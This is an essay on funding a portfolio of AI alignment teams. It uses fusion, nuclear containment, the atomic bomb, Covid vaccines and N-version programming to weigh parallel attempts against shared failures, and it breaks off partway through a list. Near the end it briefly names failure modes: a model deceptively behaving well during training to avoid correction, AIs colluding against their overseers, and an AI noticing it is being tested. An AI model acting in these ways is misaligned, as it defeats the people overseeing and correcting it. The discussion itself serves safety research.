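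If a serious attempt takes three years, a funder who starts in October 2026 can't complete one by August 2028, but can complete two by October 2032 and seven by 2050. Of these dates, only 2050 leaves time to try five teams in turn, and the funder has to choose before it knows which forecast is right. Funding every team at once misses the chance to learn between attempts if the deadline turns out to be late, while funding them in turn means some teams never start if it turns out to be early. The first mistake is easier to repair, because the funder or somebody else may be able to raise more money later. This favours starting most of the teams now and perhaps keeping some money for a second stage.

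### Grants in stages

A second stage is most useful if the first has taught the funder something. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, drew on about fifty case studies that he and his RAND colleagues had made of military projects. Klein argued that if a developer has to spend $100 million before learning anything useful, it should simply pick the option that looks best at the start. If it can learn a lot for $15 million or $20 million, it may do better to start several projects and eliminate the weak ones. Jet engines often fit the second case. Serious problems could still appear after a developer had spent $150 million, but a preliminary model costing $5 million to $15 million could give much better predictions than a design study. Developers could usually tell fairly clearly which engines would be good after spending a third to a half of the money.

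In a comment published with Klein's paper, Scherer replied that developers usually learned early whether a design was technically feasible, but learned only late how reliable it was and how much military use it would have. He also warned that parallel projects spread the best engineers thinly and can give managers more options than they have time to assess.

Alignment may have the same problem with late information. A team can perhaps show within a year that its method works on current models, but not that it will work on much more capable ones. Sequential funding depends on this information even more than staged grants do, because the funder must know that the first team has failed before it starts the second. Wei Dai worries about teams that grow too attached to their theories to give up, and such a team won't report its own failure.

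Suppose that each team has a 10% chance of having a sound approach, and that a sound approach succeeds if its team gets $1 million for the first year and $5 million afterwards. With $24 million, a funder can fund four teams to the end, which gives a 34% chance of success, or start nine teams and continue funding three after the first year. If the funder can tell by then which approaches are sound, starting nine teams raises the chance of success to 61%. If the funder can't tell and picks three teams at random, the chance is 27%. Starting nine teams is therefore better if there is more than about a 21% chance that the first year will show which approaches are sound.

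That condition is not very demanding. But the first year's results could be misleading, for example if the methods that do best on current models tend to be the ones that fail on stronger systems. The funder would then keep funding the wrong teams, and its chance of success could fall below 27%. Teams that expect a review after a year may also choose work that produces something to show by then. A funder with little confidence in early results could start fewer teams, promise each one several years of funding, and use the review only to stop teams that have lost their leader or found a fatal flaw in their approach.

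## Past programmes that backed several approaches: nuclear research and vaccines

Scherer calls the wartime atomic bomb project perhaps the most famous case of parallel funding, so it is an obvious place to look for evidence that the strategy works. But people who compare AI with nuclear research often mean fusion research, in which physicists have to hold an extremely hot gas in place, or the containment building around an ordinary power reactor. Fusion research and the bomb project both had rival methods competing for money, while the containment building is mainly an example of defence in depth.

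### Russell's comparison with fusion

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, has compared the control of AI with nuclear containment several times. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short reply on the website Edge, he proposed that AI researchers aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values instead of pure intelligence. He regarded this work as intrinsic to AI, much as containment is to fusion research. He made the same comparison in the slides for his lecture *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, in answer to the charge that people who worry about AI are Luddites. He replied that his goal was to let AI research continue by ensuring good outcomes.

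The Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Stuart Russell's website, where he expects control and safety to become central to AI as the field matures, just as containment is a primary problem for fusion researchers. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, quotes his call for "a fundamental reorientation of the field".

Russell concludes that safety belongs to the ordinary work of people who build AI. He doesn't argue that the field needs several alignment teams, and someone could agree with him completely and still want to put all the safety money into one laboratory. If every AI group took his advice, many groups would work on safety, but they might all use the same approach.

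Russell has also compared building very general AI without a way to control it to building nuclear power stations without containment. He was speaking on a World Economic Forum podcast about the open letter that asked for a six-month pause in advanced AI experiments, and he thought it irresponsible to go ahead. He and Allan Dafoe mentioned Chernobyl in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, to argue that a field should admit its risks. Neither comparison has much to do with how many teams to fund.

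The fusion comparison is also weak in one respect, because fusion researchers have to work on containment whether or not they care about safety. A machine that can't hold its plasma produces no useful energy. It can also be damaged. In Harvard Gazette's *Harvard, Princeton scientists make AI breakthrough for fusion energy* (2019), the physicist Julian Kates-Harbeck explained that an unstable plasma can escape and hit the wall of the machine, sometimes melting or vaporising parts of it. AI companies can probably sell useful products without solving alignment, so they have less reason to do what Russell recommends.

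### Four ways to hold a fusion plasma

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually of two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, and releases energy. In most designs the fuel has to reach more than 100 million degrees Celsius, where it is a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. Contact with a solid wall would cool the plasma and damage the wall. Physicists have tried several ways to hold the plasma together without that contact, which they usually call "confinement".

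A tokamak holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber. Magnetic coils create a field that runs round the ring, and a large electric current in the plasma twists the field, which stops the particles from drifting outwards. This design is fairly simple, but the current can collapse suddenly. A stellarator is also a ring, but specially shaped coils outside the plasma twist the field. It can run steadily without a large current, though its coils are hard to design and build.

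A magnetic mirror is a straight tube with a stronger magnetic field at each end, which reflects most of the particles back towards the middle. It avoids the complications of a ring, but particles leak out of the ends. Laser-driven inertial fusion uses lasers, not magnets. They heat the outside of a tiny fuel capsule, directly or by producing X-rays, so that the outer layer flies off and the rest implodes. The fuel then burns in less than a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart.

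In the 1950s the US government had something close to a portfolio of magnetic fusion research, with stellarators at Princeton, mirrors at Livermore and pinches at Los Alamos. A Soviet design, the tokamak, overtook them. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported much better results from a tokamak called T-3. Many Western physicists doubted the figures until a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow in 1969 and confirmed them. By 1970 Princeton had turned its largest stellarator into a tokamak.

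Supporters of the portfolio argument hope for roughly the same thing in alignment. A group with separate leaders had tried something different, an outside team could check the result, and rivals could copy it within about a year. The outcome also depended on a temperature measurement that both sides accepted.

The US then put most of its magnetic fusion money into tokamaks and kept mirrors as a major alternative. Livermore spent about $372 million on a large mirror machine, the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, and completed it in February 1986. The Department of Energy closed it straight away to save money, before anyone had run an experiment on it. For 1996 Congress cut the magnetic fusion budget by about a third, and Princeton shut its main tokamak in 1997. In 2008 the department cancelled a partly built stellarator at Princeton that had gone over budget.

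Laser fusion had a different source of money. The government built the National Ignition Facility at Livermore mainly to help maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions, so cuts to energy research didn't threaten it in the same way. It went on to produce one of the field's most famous results:

| Approach | Machine | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak | TFTR, Princeton | 1994 | Peak fusion power of 10.7 megawatts |
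| Tokamak | JET, England | 1997 | Peak fusion power of 16 megawatts, about two-thirds of the heating power |
| Tokamak | JET, England | October 2023 | 69 megajoules of fusion energy in one pulse of about five seconds |
| Laser | National Ignition Facility | December 2022 | 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light |
| Laser | National Ignition Facility | April 2025 | 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light |
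| Stellarator | Wendelstein 7-X, Germany | May 2025 | High performance for 43 seconds, without tritium fuel |
| Mirror | Mirror Fusion Test Facility | February 1986 | Closure before the first experiment |

The laser experiment of December 2022 was the first to release more fusion energy than the lasers delivered to the target. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver 2.05 megajoules. JET, a tokamak, produced far more energy per pulse than the 2022 experiment, but never as much as it took to heat the plasma. Nobody has built a fusion power station with any of these methods, so it isn't clear which approach has won. A funder who wanted the 2022 result would have benefited from the US keeping its lasers, though the government kept them for military reasons, not as a hedge against the failure of tokamaks.

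Closing the mirror machine seems harder to defend than declining to build it, because the construction money was already spent and the department only had to weigh the running costs against the value of what the experiments might show. The department may still have been right to close it, since mirrors had serious problems and the budget was shrinking, but physicists lost the chance to learn what the machine could do. In 2024 a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison started a much smaller mirror machine with superconducting magnets stronger than any Livermore could have bought in the 1980s. Progress in another field may make an abandoned approach worth funding again, but someone has to remember enough about it to restart the work.

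Fusion research also shows why it might make sense to back fewer approaches. Larger tokamaks generally hold their heat better, so five small ones can't replace one large one. If a funder can't afford two large machines but insists on variety, it may get several that are too small to help answer the important questions. Alignment research that needs the largest AI models may have the same problem, but mathematical work and experiments on small models probably don't.

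### The building around a reactor

An ordinary nuclear power reactor splits heavy atoms into intensely radioactive products. These keep giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so the fuel can melt if the cooling fails. A containment building, usually made of steel or steel-lined concrete, surrounds the reactor and its main cooling pipes. If a pipe bursts, the building has to hold in the steam and any radioactive material that comes out with it.

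Manufacturers developed rival designs for containing the steam released in a reactor accident. A large dry containment has enough space and strength to withstand the steam. General Electric's pressure-suppression containments send the steam through a pool of water, which condenses it and allows a smaller building. Westinghouse also sold an ice condenser, in which the steam passes over baskets of ice.

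Engineers tested nuclear containments with mock-ups and scale models to avoid bursting one at a working power station. General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric tested pressure suppression with mock-ups before they relied on it. In 1987 Sandia National Laboratories pumped gas into a one-sixth-scale reinforced-concrete model until it failed. The model held about three times its design pressure before its steel liner tore. Because engineers know how pressure and concrete behave at full size, this is a much better test than alignment researchers have for systems that nobody has built yet.

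Regulators could not easily drop a bad design, even when there were competing ones. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a safety adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission, recommended that the commission stop accepting pressure-suppression containments. His colleague Joseph Hendrie found the proposal attractive, but warned that the industry and the regulators had accepted the design so widely that a reversal could end nuclear power.

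Engineers developing a containment building gain something from having several designs, because every later power station can copy the best one. Once the stations are running, though, each reactor needs its own protection, because a sound containment at one station does not protect a reactor at another. Engineers provide this protection in layers. Ceramic fuel pellets trap most of the radioactive material, metal tubes surround the pellets, the steel vessel and pipes hold the cooling water, and the containment building encloses them all.

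At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of one reactor's fuel melted, but the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled the power supplies for cooling, and fuel melted in three reactors. All three had General Electric pressure-suppression containments, and all three containments leaked. Dung and Mai (2025) raise the same issue for AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, where the value of defence in depth depends on how far the protections fail together. The containment example therefore supports combining alignment methods on one system, but gives little support for funding five teams in the hope that one succeeds.

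### The atomic bomb

The bomb project fits the portfolio argument much better. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. The two are very hard to separate because they are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by little more than 1%. In May 1942 US officials had five ways to get material for a bomb, and Scherer reports that they expected each to cost about $100 million.

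Three of the methods separated uranium. Gaseous diffusion pushed a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. Electromagnetic separation sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. A centrifuge spun the gas so that the heavier molecules gathered near the outside. The other two made plutonium, which also works in a bomb, by exposing uranium-238 to neutrons inside a reactor. One used graphite to slow the neutrons and the other heavy water.

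The experts' ranking of these methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they considered gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge the best choices. The centrifuge proved intractable, and in November 1942 the government cancelled the planned centrifuge production plant. Scherer says the government took the other four methods into production. For heavy water, though, this meant a small research reactor and plants to make the water, and the plutonium for the wartime bombs came from graphite reactors.

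Nobody could reliably rank the methods of making bomb material. If officials had funded only the two favourites of December 1941, one would have failed and the other would probably not have produced bomb-grade uranium by August 1945. Scherer quotes an older claim by Hitch and McKean that the method behind the first bomb had at first seemed one of the least promising, but points out that they never said which method they meant or when experts had held that view. Gaseous diffusion, one of the methods that produced the Hiroshima uranium, ranked near the top in 1941.

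The cost was also hard to predict. By the end of 1945, the gaseous diffusion plant had cost about $512 million, the electromagnetic plant about $478 million and the plutonium works at Hanford about $390 million. A funder who had set aside $500 million for five approaches could not have paid for any two of these plants.

The uranium methods were also combined, and by 1945 three of them were stages of one production line. In 1944 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had suggested adding liquid thermal diffusion, which the main project had passed over but the US Navy had continued to develop. In this process, the lighter form of uranium, uranium-235, tends to move towards the hot side of a narrow gap. Thermal diffusion could not produce bomb material economically, but it could raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to nearly 0.9%. The gaseous diffusion plant then raised it to several per cent,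 and the electromagnetic plant to more than 80%.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ leaves out this kind of benefit, so thermal diffusion would count as a failure under it. An alignment team could produce a similarly useful part, such as a way to detect deception that makes another team's training method safer, but somebody must know both teams' work well enough to see how they fit together. Independent alignment teams have no equivalent of General Leslie Groves, the bomb project's single military director, who could order one plant to send its output to another.

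The Manhattan Project also hedged on the design of the bomb itself. One design fired one piece of uranium into another through a gun barrel. The other, called implosion, used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. Los Alamos at first planned to use a gun for plutonium as well, but in 1944 its physicists discovered that plutonium from the large reactors would start to react too early in a gun, and they abandoned that design. A small group had been working on implosion since 1943, so the laboratory could expand an existing effort. The US used the uranium gun bomb at Hiroshima and the plutonium implosion bomb at Nagasaki.

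The small implosion group is probably the most encouraging example for someone who wants to fund minor approaches in alignment. It only had to keep some people and knowledge in place until a problem with the main design became clear. The laboratory controlled both projects, so it could then move many staff to implosion within weeks. A foundation that funds a small second team should ask how it would expand that team if the leading approach failed, and who would join.

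### Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020, the US government built a portfolio of Covid-19 vaccines through Operation Warp Speed. Two of the programme's leaders described its strategy in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (Slaoui and Hepburn, 2020). They aimed to have two candidates for each of four technologies, partly because a technology might turn out to be unsafe, ineffective or too hard to manufacture.

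Six of the candidates received most of the money. Two used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for a person's cells to make the virus's spike protein. Another two used a harmless virus to carry the instructions. The other two contained the protein itself and an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

| Developers | Technology | Main US commitments by August 2020 | What happened |
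|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.48 billion | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Carrier virus | $1.46 billion | US authorisation in February 2021, with restrictions from 2022 because of rare blood clots |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Carrier virus | Up to $1.2 billion | UK authorisation in December 2020, none in the US |
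| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | US authorisation in July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion | Weak response in older adults in 2020, EU approval in November 2022 |

These commitments add up to about $10.8 billion. The fourth technology used viruses that can still multiply. Merck had two candidates of this kind and stopped developing both in January 2021 after they produced weak immune responses.

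The order of success would have been hard to guess. Before 2020 no regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine, while protein vaccines had been in use for decades and Sanofi was one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers. If the government had backed only protein vaccines, Americans might have waited until the summer of 2022 for a vaccine. Both mRNA candidates succeeded first, which suggests that the technology mattered as well as the company. But an mRNA vaccine tested by the German firm CureVac was only about 48% effective, so two teams using a similar method can get very different results.

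An invented example shows why the government wanted several technologies. Suppose each technology has a 50% chance of being suitable, and each candidate based on a suitable technology has a 60% chance of success. Each candidate then has a 30% chance overall. If six candidates all use one technology, there is about a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. With three technologies and two candidates for each, the chance is 80%, and with six technologies it is 88%. Most of the improvement comes from the first few technologies, so little is lost by leaving out the sixth if the only team available to work on it is weak.

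The government also paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked, accepting that it might have to throw some away. Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, estimated that the pandemic would cost the US about $16 trillion. If vaccines could prevent even a tenth of that, spending $10.8 billion would be worthwhile for an increase of about 0.7 percentage points in the chance of having one, so the case for spending it hardly depends on the exact odds.

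It's less clear how much the portfolio contributed to the result. Pfizer took no US government money for development, and the $1.95 billion was a promise to buy doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. BioNTech and Pfizer had other reasons to proceed, including the prospect of selling the vaccine worldwide. Moderna relied much more on public money and on earlier work with government scientists. Without the portfolio, the US might still have had the Pfizer vaccine in December 2020, but it would have had fewer doses and no second vaccine.

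Those extra doses were valuable because the first contracts with Pfizer and Moderna covered 100 million doses each, together enough to give two doses to 100 million people in a country of about 330 million. A vaccine is a best-shot good while researchers are looking for a formula, but once they have one, the number of people protected depends on the total output of all the factories. The second successful vaccine therefore had much of the value of the first. An alignment method is easier to copy, so a second success would mostly be useful as a check on the first or as another layer of protection. The vaccine programme therefore makes a large portfolio look better than it would be for a problem where one success is enough.

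### What extra competitors did in software contests

Large programmes are difficult to learn from because nobody can rerun them with fewer teams. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) avoided this difficulty by studying 9,661 programming contests on the platform TopCoder. In each contest, people tried to solve the same problem within a time limit, and the platform scored their programs objectively. The number of competitors varied, so the researchers could compare the typical and best results of larger and smaller contests.

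In the study, extra competitors had two opposite effects. Each person had a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to try hard, which lowered performance in general. But having more people also made an exceptional solution more likely. The loss of effort mattered more for relatively predictable problems, while the best result improved for more uncertain ones, identified by the number of different areas of knowledge a solution drew on. Extra competitors also reduced effort less when the problem was more uncertain.

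Suppose scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. On average, the best of ten competitors will score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty 1.87. Suppose also that doubling the field from ten to twenty lowers everyone's score by five points because they try less hard. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the larger field adds 3.3 points to the best score and the reduced effort subtracts five, so the winning score falls by 1.7. If the standard deviation is 30, the larger field adds 9.9 points and the winning score rises by 4.9.

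Alignment research is highly uncertain, so the study gives some support to funding more teams. That support is limited because the contests took hours at most, had a correct answer, and cost the organisers very little for each extra contestant. An extra alignment team may cost millions of dollars a year, and if that money comes from the other teams' budgets, those teams will lose funding as well as motivation.

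The effect on effort could also be smaller in alignment, because researchers earn a salary whether or not they solve the problem first. The effect might return if funders gave large prizes for a solution or renewed only the leading team's grants. A funder who wants many teams should probably pay them for good work on their own approaches rather than make each grant depend on beating the others.

### What alignment lacks

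In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina object to the popular idea of a crash programme to build advanced AI. Most of their points also apply to alignment. The bomb project started in 1942 with about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics behind it, so it faced mainly engineering problems. They think funding a crash programme in a field whose principles are unknown would be much riskier.

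As far as anyone can tell, the five methods that officials listed in 1942 were all physically sound. Even the centrifuge eventually worked, and Scherer notes that it later became the preferred method of low-income nations. The main uncertainty was therefore about time and cost, as in Nelson's fighter example. Someone who lists five approaches to alignment can't be confident that any of them would work, even with unlimited time.

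Martin and Halina also stress that success was easy to recognise. After the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, everyone on the project knew they had succeeded. The vaccine developers had nearly as good a test. Pfizer gave about 44,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and waited for people to fall ill. Of the first 170 cases that counted, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, an effectiveness of 95%. An alignment team can't test a future superhuman system this way, because that would mean deploying it in the real world many times and counting the disasters.

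The US nuclear programme also had enough experts to staff several methods. Many of Europe's leading physicists had moved to the US in the 1930s, and the war allowed the government to bring a large share of the relevant experts into one project. Alignment, by contrast, has a shortage of research leaders, so a new team may have to recruit its leader from an existing team.

Money may be the most important difference. Martin and Halina put the cost of the bomb project at $2 billion, or about $30 billion at 2019 prices, and think a government will spend that much on one technical project only when it is unusually determined, probably in wartime. They contrast it with the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 when its cost had reached $12 billion. In both the war and the pandemic, the government could add an approach by increasing the total budget,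 and every serious candidate got enough money to proceed. These successes are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a funder has to cut one team's budget to create another. Fusion is a better guide, and there the government gave up most of its alternatives.

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, a forum post about AI safety, draws a more favourable lesson from physics. It contrasts the bomb project, whose narrow goal was chosen by a government, with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where scientists pool money for equipment that no single group could afford. It argues that AI safety has no agreed goal and that choosing one too early could shut out useful ideas, so researchers should share facilities while pursuing different lines of work. Of the nuclear comparisons, this comes closest to recommending a portfolio. It also suggests a partial answer to the expense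 of research, since several alignment teams could share access to large models instead of each paying for its own, but whoever runs the facility can still decide which approaches get to use it.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and sorted them into four areas: the early governance of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of these areas is about dividing a research budget. Hatz argues that a comparison can still be useful when the two technologies are very different, for instance as a warning about policies that won't transfer.

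Hatz reports that Ord looked at how Soviet spies had learned the secrets of the bomb project, and rejected the idea of leaving AI safety until shortly before developers achieve powerful AI. Ord argued that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, rival projects would be close behind and the leader would have little time for safety. If Ord is right, a funder can't count on a long pause near the end in which to try one approach after another.

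Another problem with learning from these programmes is that people remember the successes. Scherer mentions that Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp, and that the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and took five of them further. He admits that there is no systematic evidence on how common parallel research is, though he sees reason to think that the well-known examples are not unusual. Even if he's right, that doesn't show how often the strategy works, because failed searches are less likely to become well known.

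Some famous successes also came from choosing one approach on paper. NASA compared several ways of reaching the Moon, picked one in 1962 and built only that. It could do so because engineers could calculate the weight of each rocket and spacecraft fairly accurately before building them.

The search for an HIV vaccine has not succeeded after four decades, although researchers have tried proteins, carrier viruses and combinations of the two in large trials. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The best result so far came from a trial in Thailand that reported in 2009, in which the vaccine reduced infections by about 31%. Researchers stopped a trial of a similar vaccine in South Africa in 2020 because it wasn't working. Much of the same scientific community, using some of the same technologies, produced several Covid-19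 vaccines within two years.

The viruses explain much of the difference. HIV changes very quickly and attacks the immune system that a vaccine has to train, and almost nobody clears an infection without help. In 2020 vaccine developers already knew that most people recovered from Covid-19, which meant the immune system could defeat the virus. They could therefore reasonably expect at least one of several vaccines to work. Alignment funders have no comparable evidence that at least one of the approaches they back will succeed.

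## Whether the teams fail for the same reasons

Five alignment teams could all face the same obstacle, as the HIV vaccine researchers did when they used several technologies against one difficult virus. The teams may have separate leaders and different methods, but they all need people to be able to judge the work of a system much more capable than they are, and all five will fail if people can't.

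### How a shared assumption limits the gain

Suppose five teams rely on one assumption, which has a 40% chance of being true. If it is true, each team has a 25% chance of success, whatever happens to the others. If it is false, they all fail. Each team's overall chance is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, just as in the original example of five independent teams. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds is now

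0.4 × (1 − 0.75⁵) = 30.5%

instead of 41%. More generally, if the assumption is true with probability q and each team then has a chance r, the chance that at least one of n teams succeeds is

q × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

This can't exceed q, however many teams the funder pays for.

| Number of teams | Chance of success if unrelated | Chance of success with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
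| 2 | 19% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 37.7% |
| 20 | 88% | 39.9% |

The second team still adds 7.5 points, not much less than the 9 points an unrelated one would add. But going from ten teams to twenty adds only about two points.

A funder could easily miss this by comparing teams two at a time. In the example, the correlation between any two teams' results is only about 0.17, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. A funder couldn't detect the problem from each team's individual chance of success either. If the assumption had only a 20% chance of being true but each team then had a 50% chance of succeeding, each team's overall chance would still be 10%, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds would be only 19.4%. So for the same individual chances, the overlap does the most harm when each team would probably succeed if the central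 assumption were true.

All alignment teams share at least one assumption, that the problem has a solution. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can generally guarantee alignment across the conditions in which people will use AI, because verification, safeguards on a running system and alignment training can each fail in important ways. It adds that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. The argument is weaker if a team aims only to make disasters very unlikely, rather than to guarantee alignment, though even that may be impossible.

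Doubt about whether any solution exists doesn't affect how to divide an alignment budget. If a funder estimates each team's chance of success assuming a solution exists, and then decides that one is only 60% likely to exist, the chance of success under every possible division falls to 60% of what it was, so the same division is still best. The doubt does give the funder a reason to spend less on alignment research relative to other ways of reducing the risk.

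### What another team adds

Adding a team increases the chance that at least one team succeeds. The increase equals the new team's chance of success multiplied by the probability that all the other teams fail, given that the new one succeeds.

The words "if it succeeds" matter because one team's success can be evidence about the others. Suppose the funder already pays for four teams with the shared assumption and is considering a fifth that also shares it. If the fifth team succeeds, the assumption must be true, so each of the other four has a 25% chance of success, and the probability that all four fail is 0.75⁴, or 31.6%. The fifth team has a 10% chance of success overall, so it adds 0.10 × 0.316, or 3.2 percentage points, to the chance that at least one team succeeds.

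Now suppose the fifth team is unrelated to the others and has only a 5% chance of success. Its success doesn't depend on their assumption, so the probability that the other four all fail is still 72.7% if it succeeds. It therefore adds 0.05 × 0.727, or 3.6 percentage points, to the chance that at least one team succeeds. If the two candidates cost the same, the funder should choose this one, even though it is half as likely to succeed.

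The difference between 3.2 and 3.6 points is small, and nobody can estimate a research team's chances that precisely. A funder who thinks an unusual approach has a 5% chance may be overestimating it tenfold, in which case funding it adds less than half a point. The case for the unrelated team becomes stronger as the number of similar teams grows. An unrelated team needs at least a 4.4% chance to be the better choice when there are four similar teams, but only about 1.2% when there are nine.

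A team whose approach works only when the others' assumption is false is even more useful, because its 5% chance of success adds a full five percentage points to the chance that at least one team succeeds. An example may be a team that designs safety methods for a kind of AI unlike today's, if the other teams' methods work only on today's kind.

### Programs that fail together

A forum comment on MIRI's research argued for having several alignment teams by comparing them with software teams at NASA. It described three teams writing the same program separately and the programs deciding every question by majority vote. The hope is that the teams won't all make a mistake in the same place. Computer scientists call this method N-version programming, and since the 1980s they have tested whether separate teams make different mistakes.

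Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at universities in Virginia and California the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

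Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of these. If the failures were unrelated, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 127 inputs on which two or more failed, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

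The programmers were students at two universities, but all the common faults Knight and Leveson had found at that stage involved programs from both. The participant with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as others. In one common fault, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line.

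Supporters of N-version programming, including its leading advocate Algirdas Avizienis, blamed the results on poor testing and undisciplined methods. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that, where figures existed, their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments. They also cited a study led by David Eckhardt of NASA, with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, which found that the programs did not fail independently. Eckhardt's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains why redundancy that works for hardware may not work for software. Hardware parts often fail from wear, which can happen to each part separately, whereas software fails from design mistakes.

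The reply also contains a finding that may matter more for alignment. Programs often failed on the same input because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly. Similarly, two alignment approaches with no obvious assumption in common could both fail in the same difficult situation, such as when an AI can tell whether people are testing it. A funder who looks only for shared assumptions could miss this overlap.

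Voting still helped. According to the reply, the average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while groups of three that voted failed on about 4 in 100,000, or roughly one-seventeenth as often. Given the programs' individual failure rates, the groups would have failed only about one-six-hundredth as often if the failures had been unrelated. Knight and Leveson said the method may be much less reliable than calculations with independent failures suggest, but they didn't say that people should never use it. They also warned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others.

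The NASA comparison is also imperfect because a vote needs most of the programs to be right, while the portfolio argument needs only one team to succeed. Five of Knight and Leveson's programs picked at random would have had about a 75% chance of including at least one that never failed, compared with 22% for a single program. But whoever picked them would also have had to know which one it was. Knight and Leveson could tell because they had a reference program, and alignment researchers have nothing like it.

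*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The study used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the first tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake of using the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them, which can differ.

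Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong support for the method. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program failed about 173 times. The share with no failures rose only from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. Extra versions protect much better against a mistake that one programmer makes than against one that many make.

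### Several protections on one system

Shared failures matter even more for defence in depth, which relies on the protections not failing together. Dung and Mai give the example of ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail at once one time in ten billion, but if the failures always coincide, the ten protections are no better than a single one.

Even a small chance of a shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit of having several protections. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a condition that makes all ten protections fail, and that they otherwise fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%. Adding an eleventh protection that fails under the same condition would make almost no difference, but adding one that still works half the time under that condition would cut the risk to about 0.5%, even if it were otherwise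 rather unreliable.

Tests can't easily rule out an overlap this small. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. Checking a claim of one failure in ten billion would take billions of trials under realistic conditions, and for alignment some of those conditions don't exist yet.

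Dung and Mai therefore tried to work out in advance which alignment techniques would fail together. They chose seven techniques that aim to make an AI safe through its training or design. Three of them work with the way companies already train models: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

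The other four are more varied. In AI debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and change them. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.

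Dung and Mai compared these techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety:

- Safety cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance that the technique brings.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- Early deception: early in training, a model already tends to behave well only to avoid correction.
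- Collusion: several AIs cooperate against the people who rely on them to check each other.
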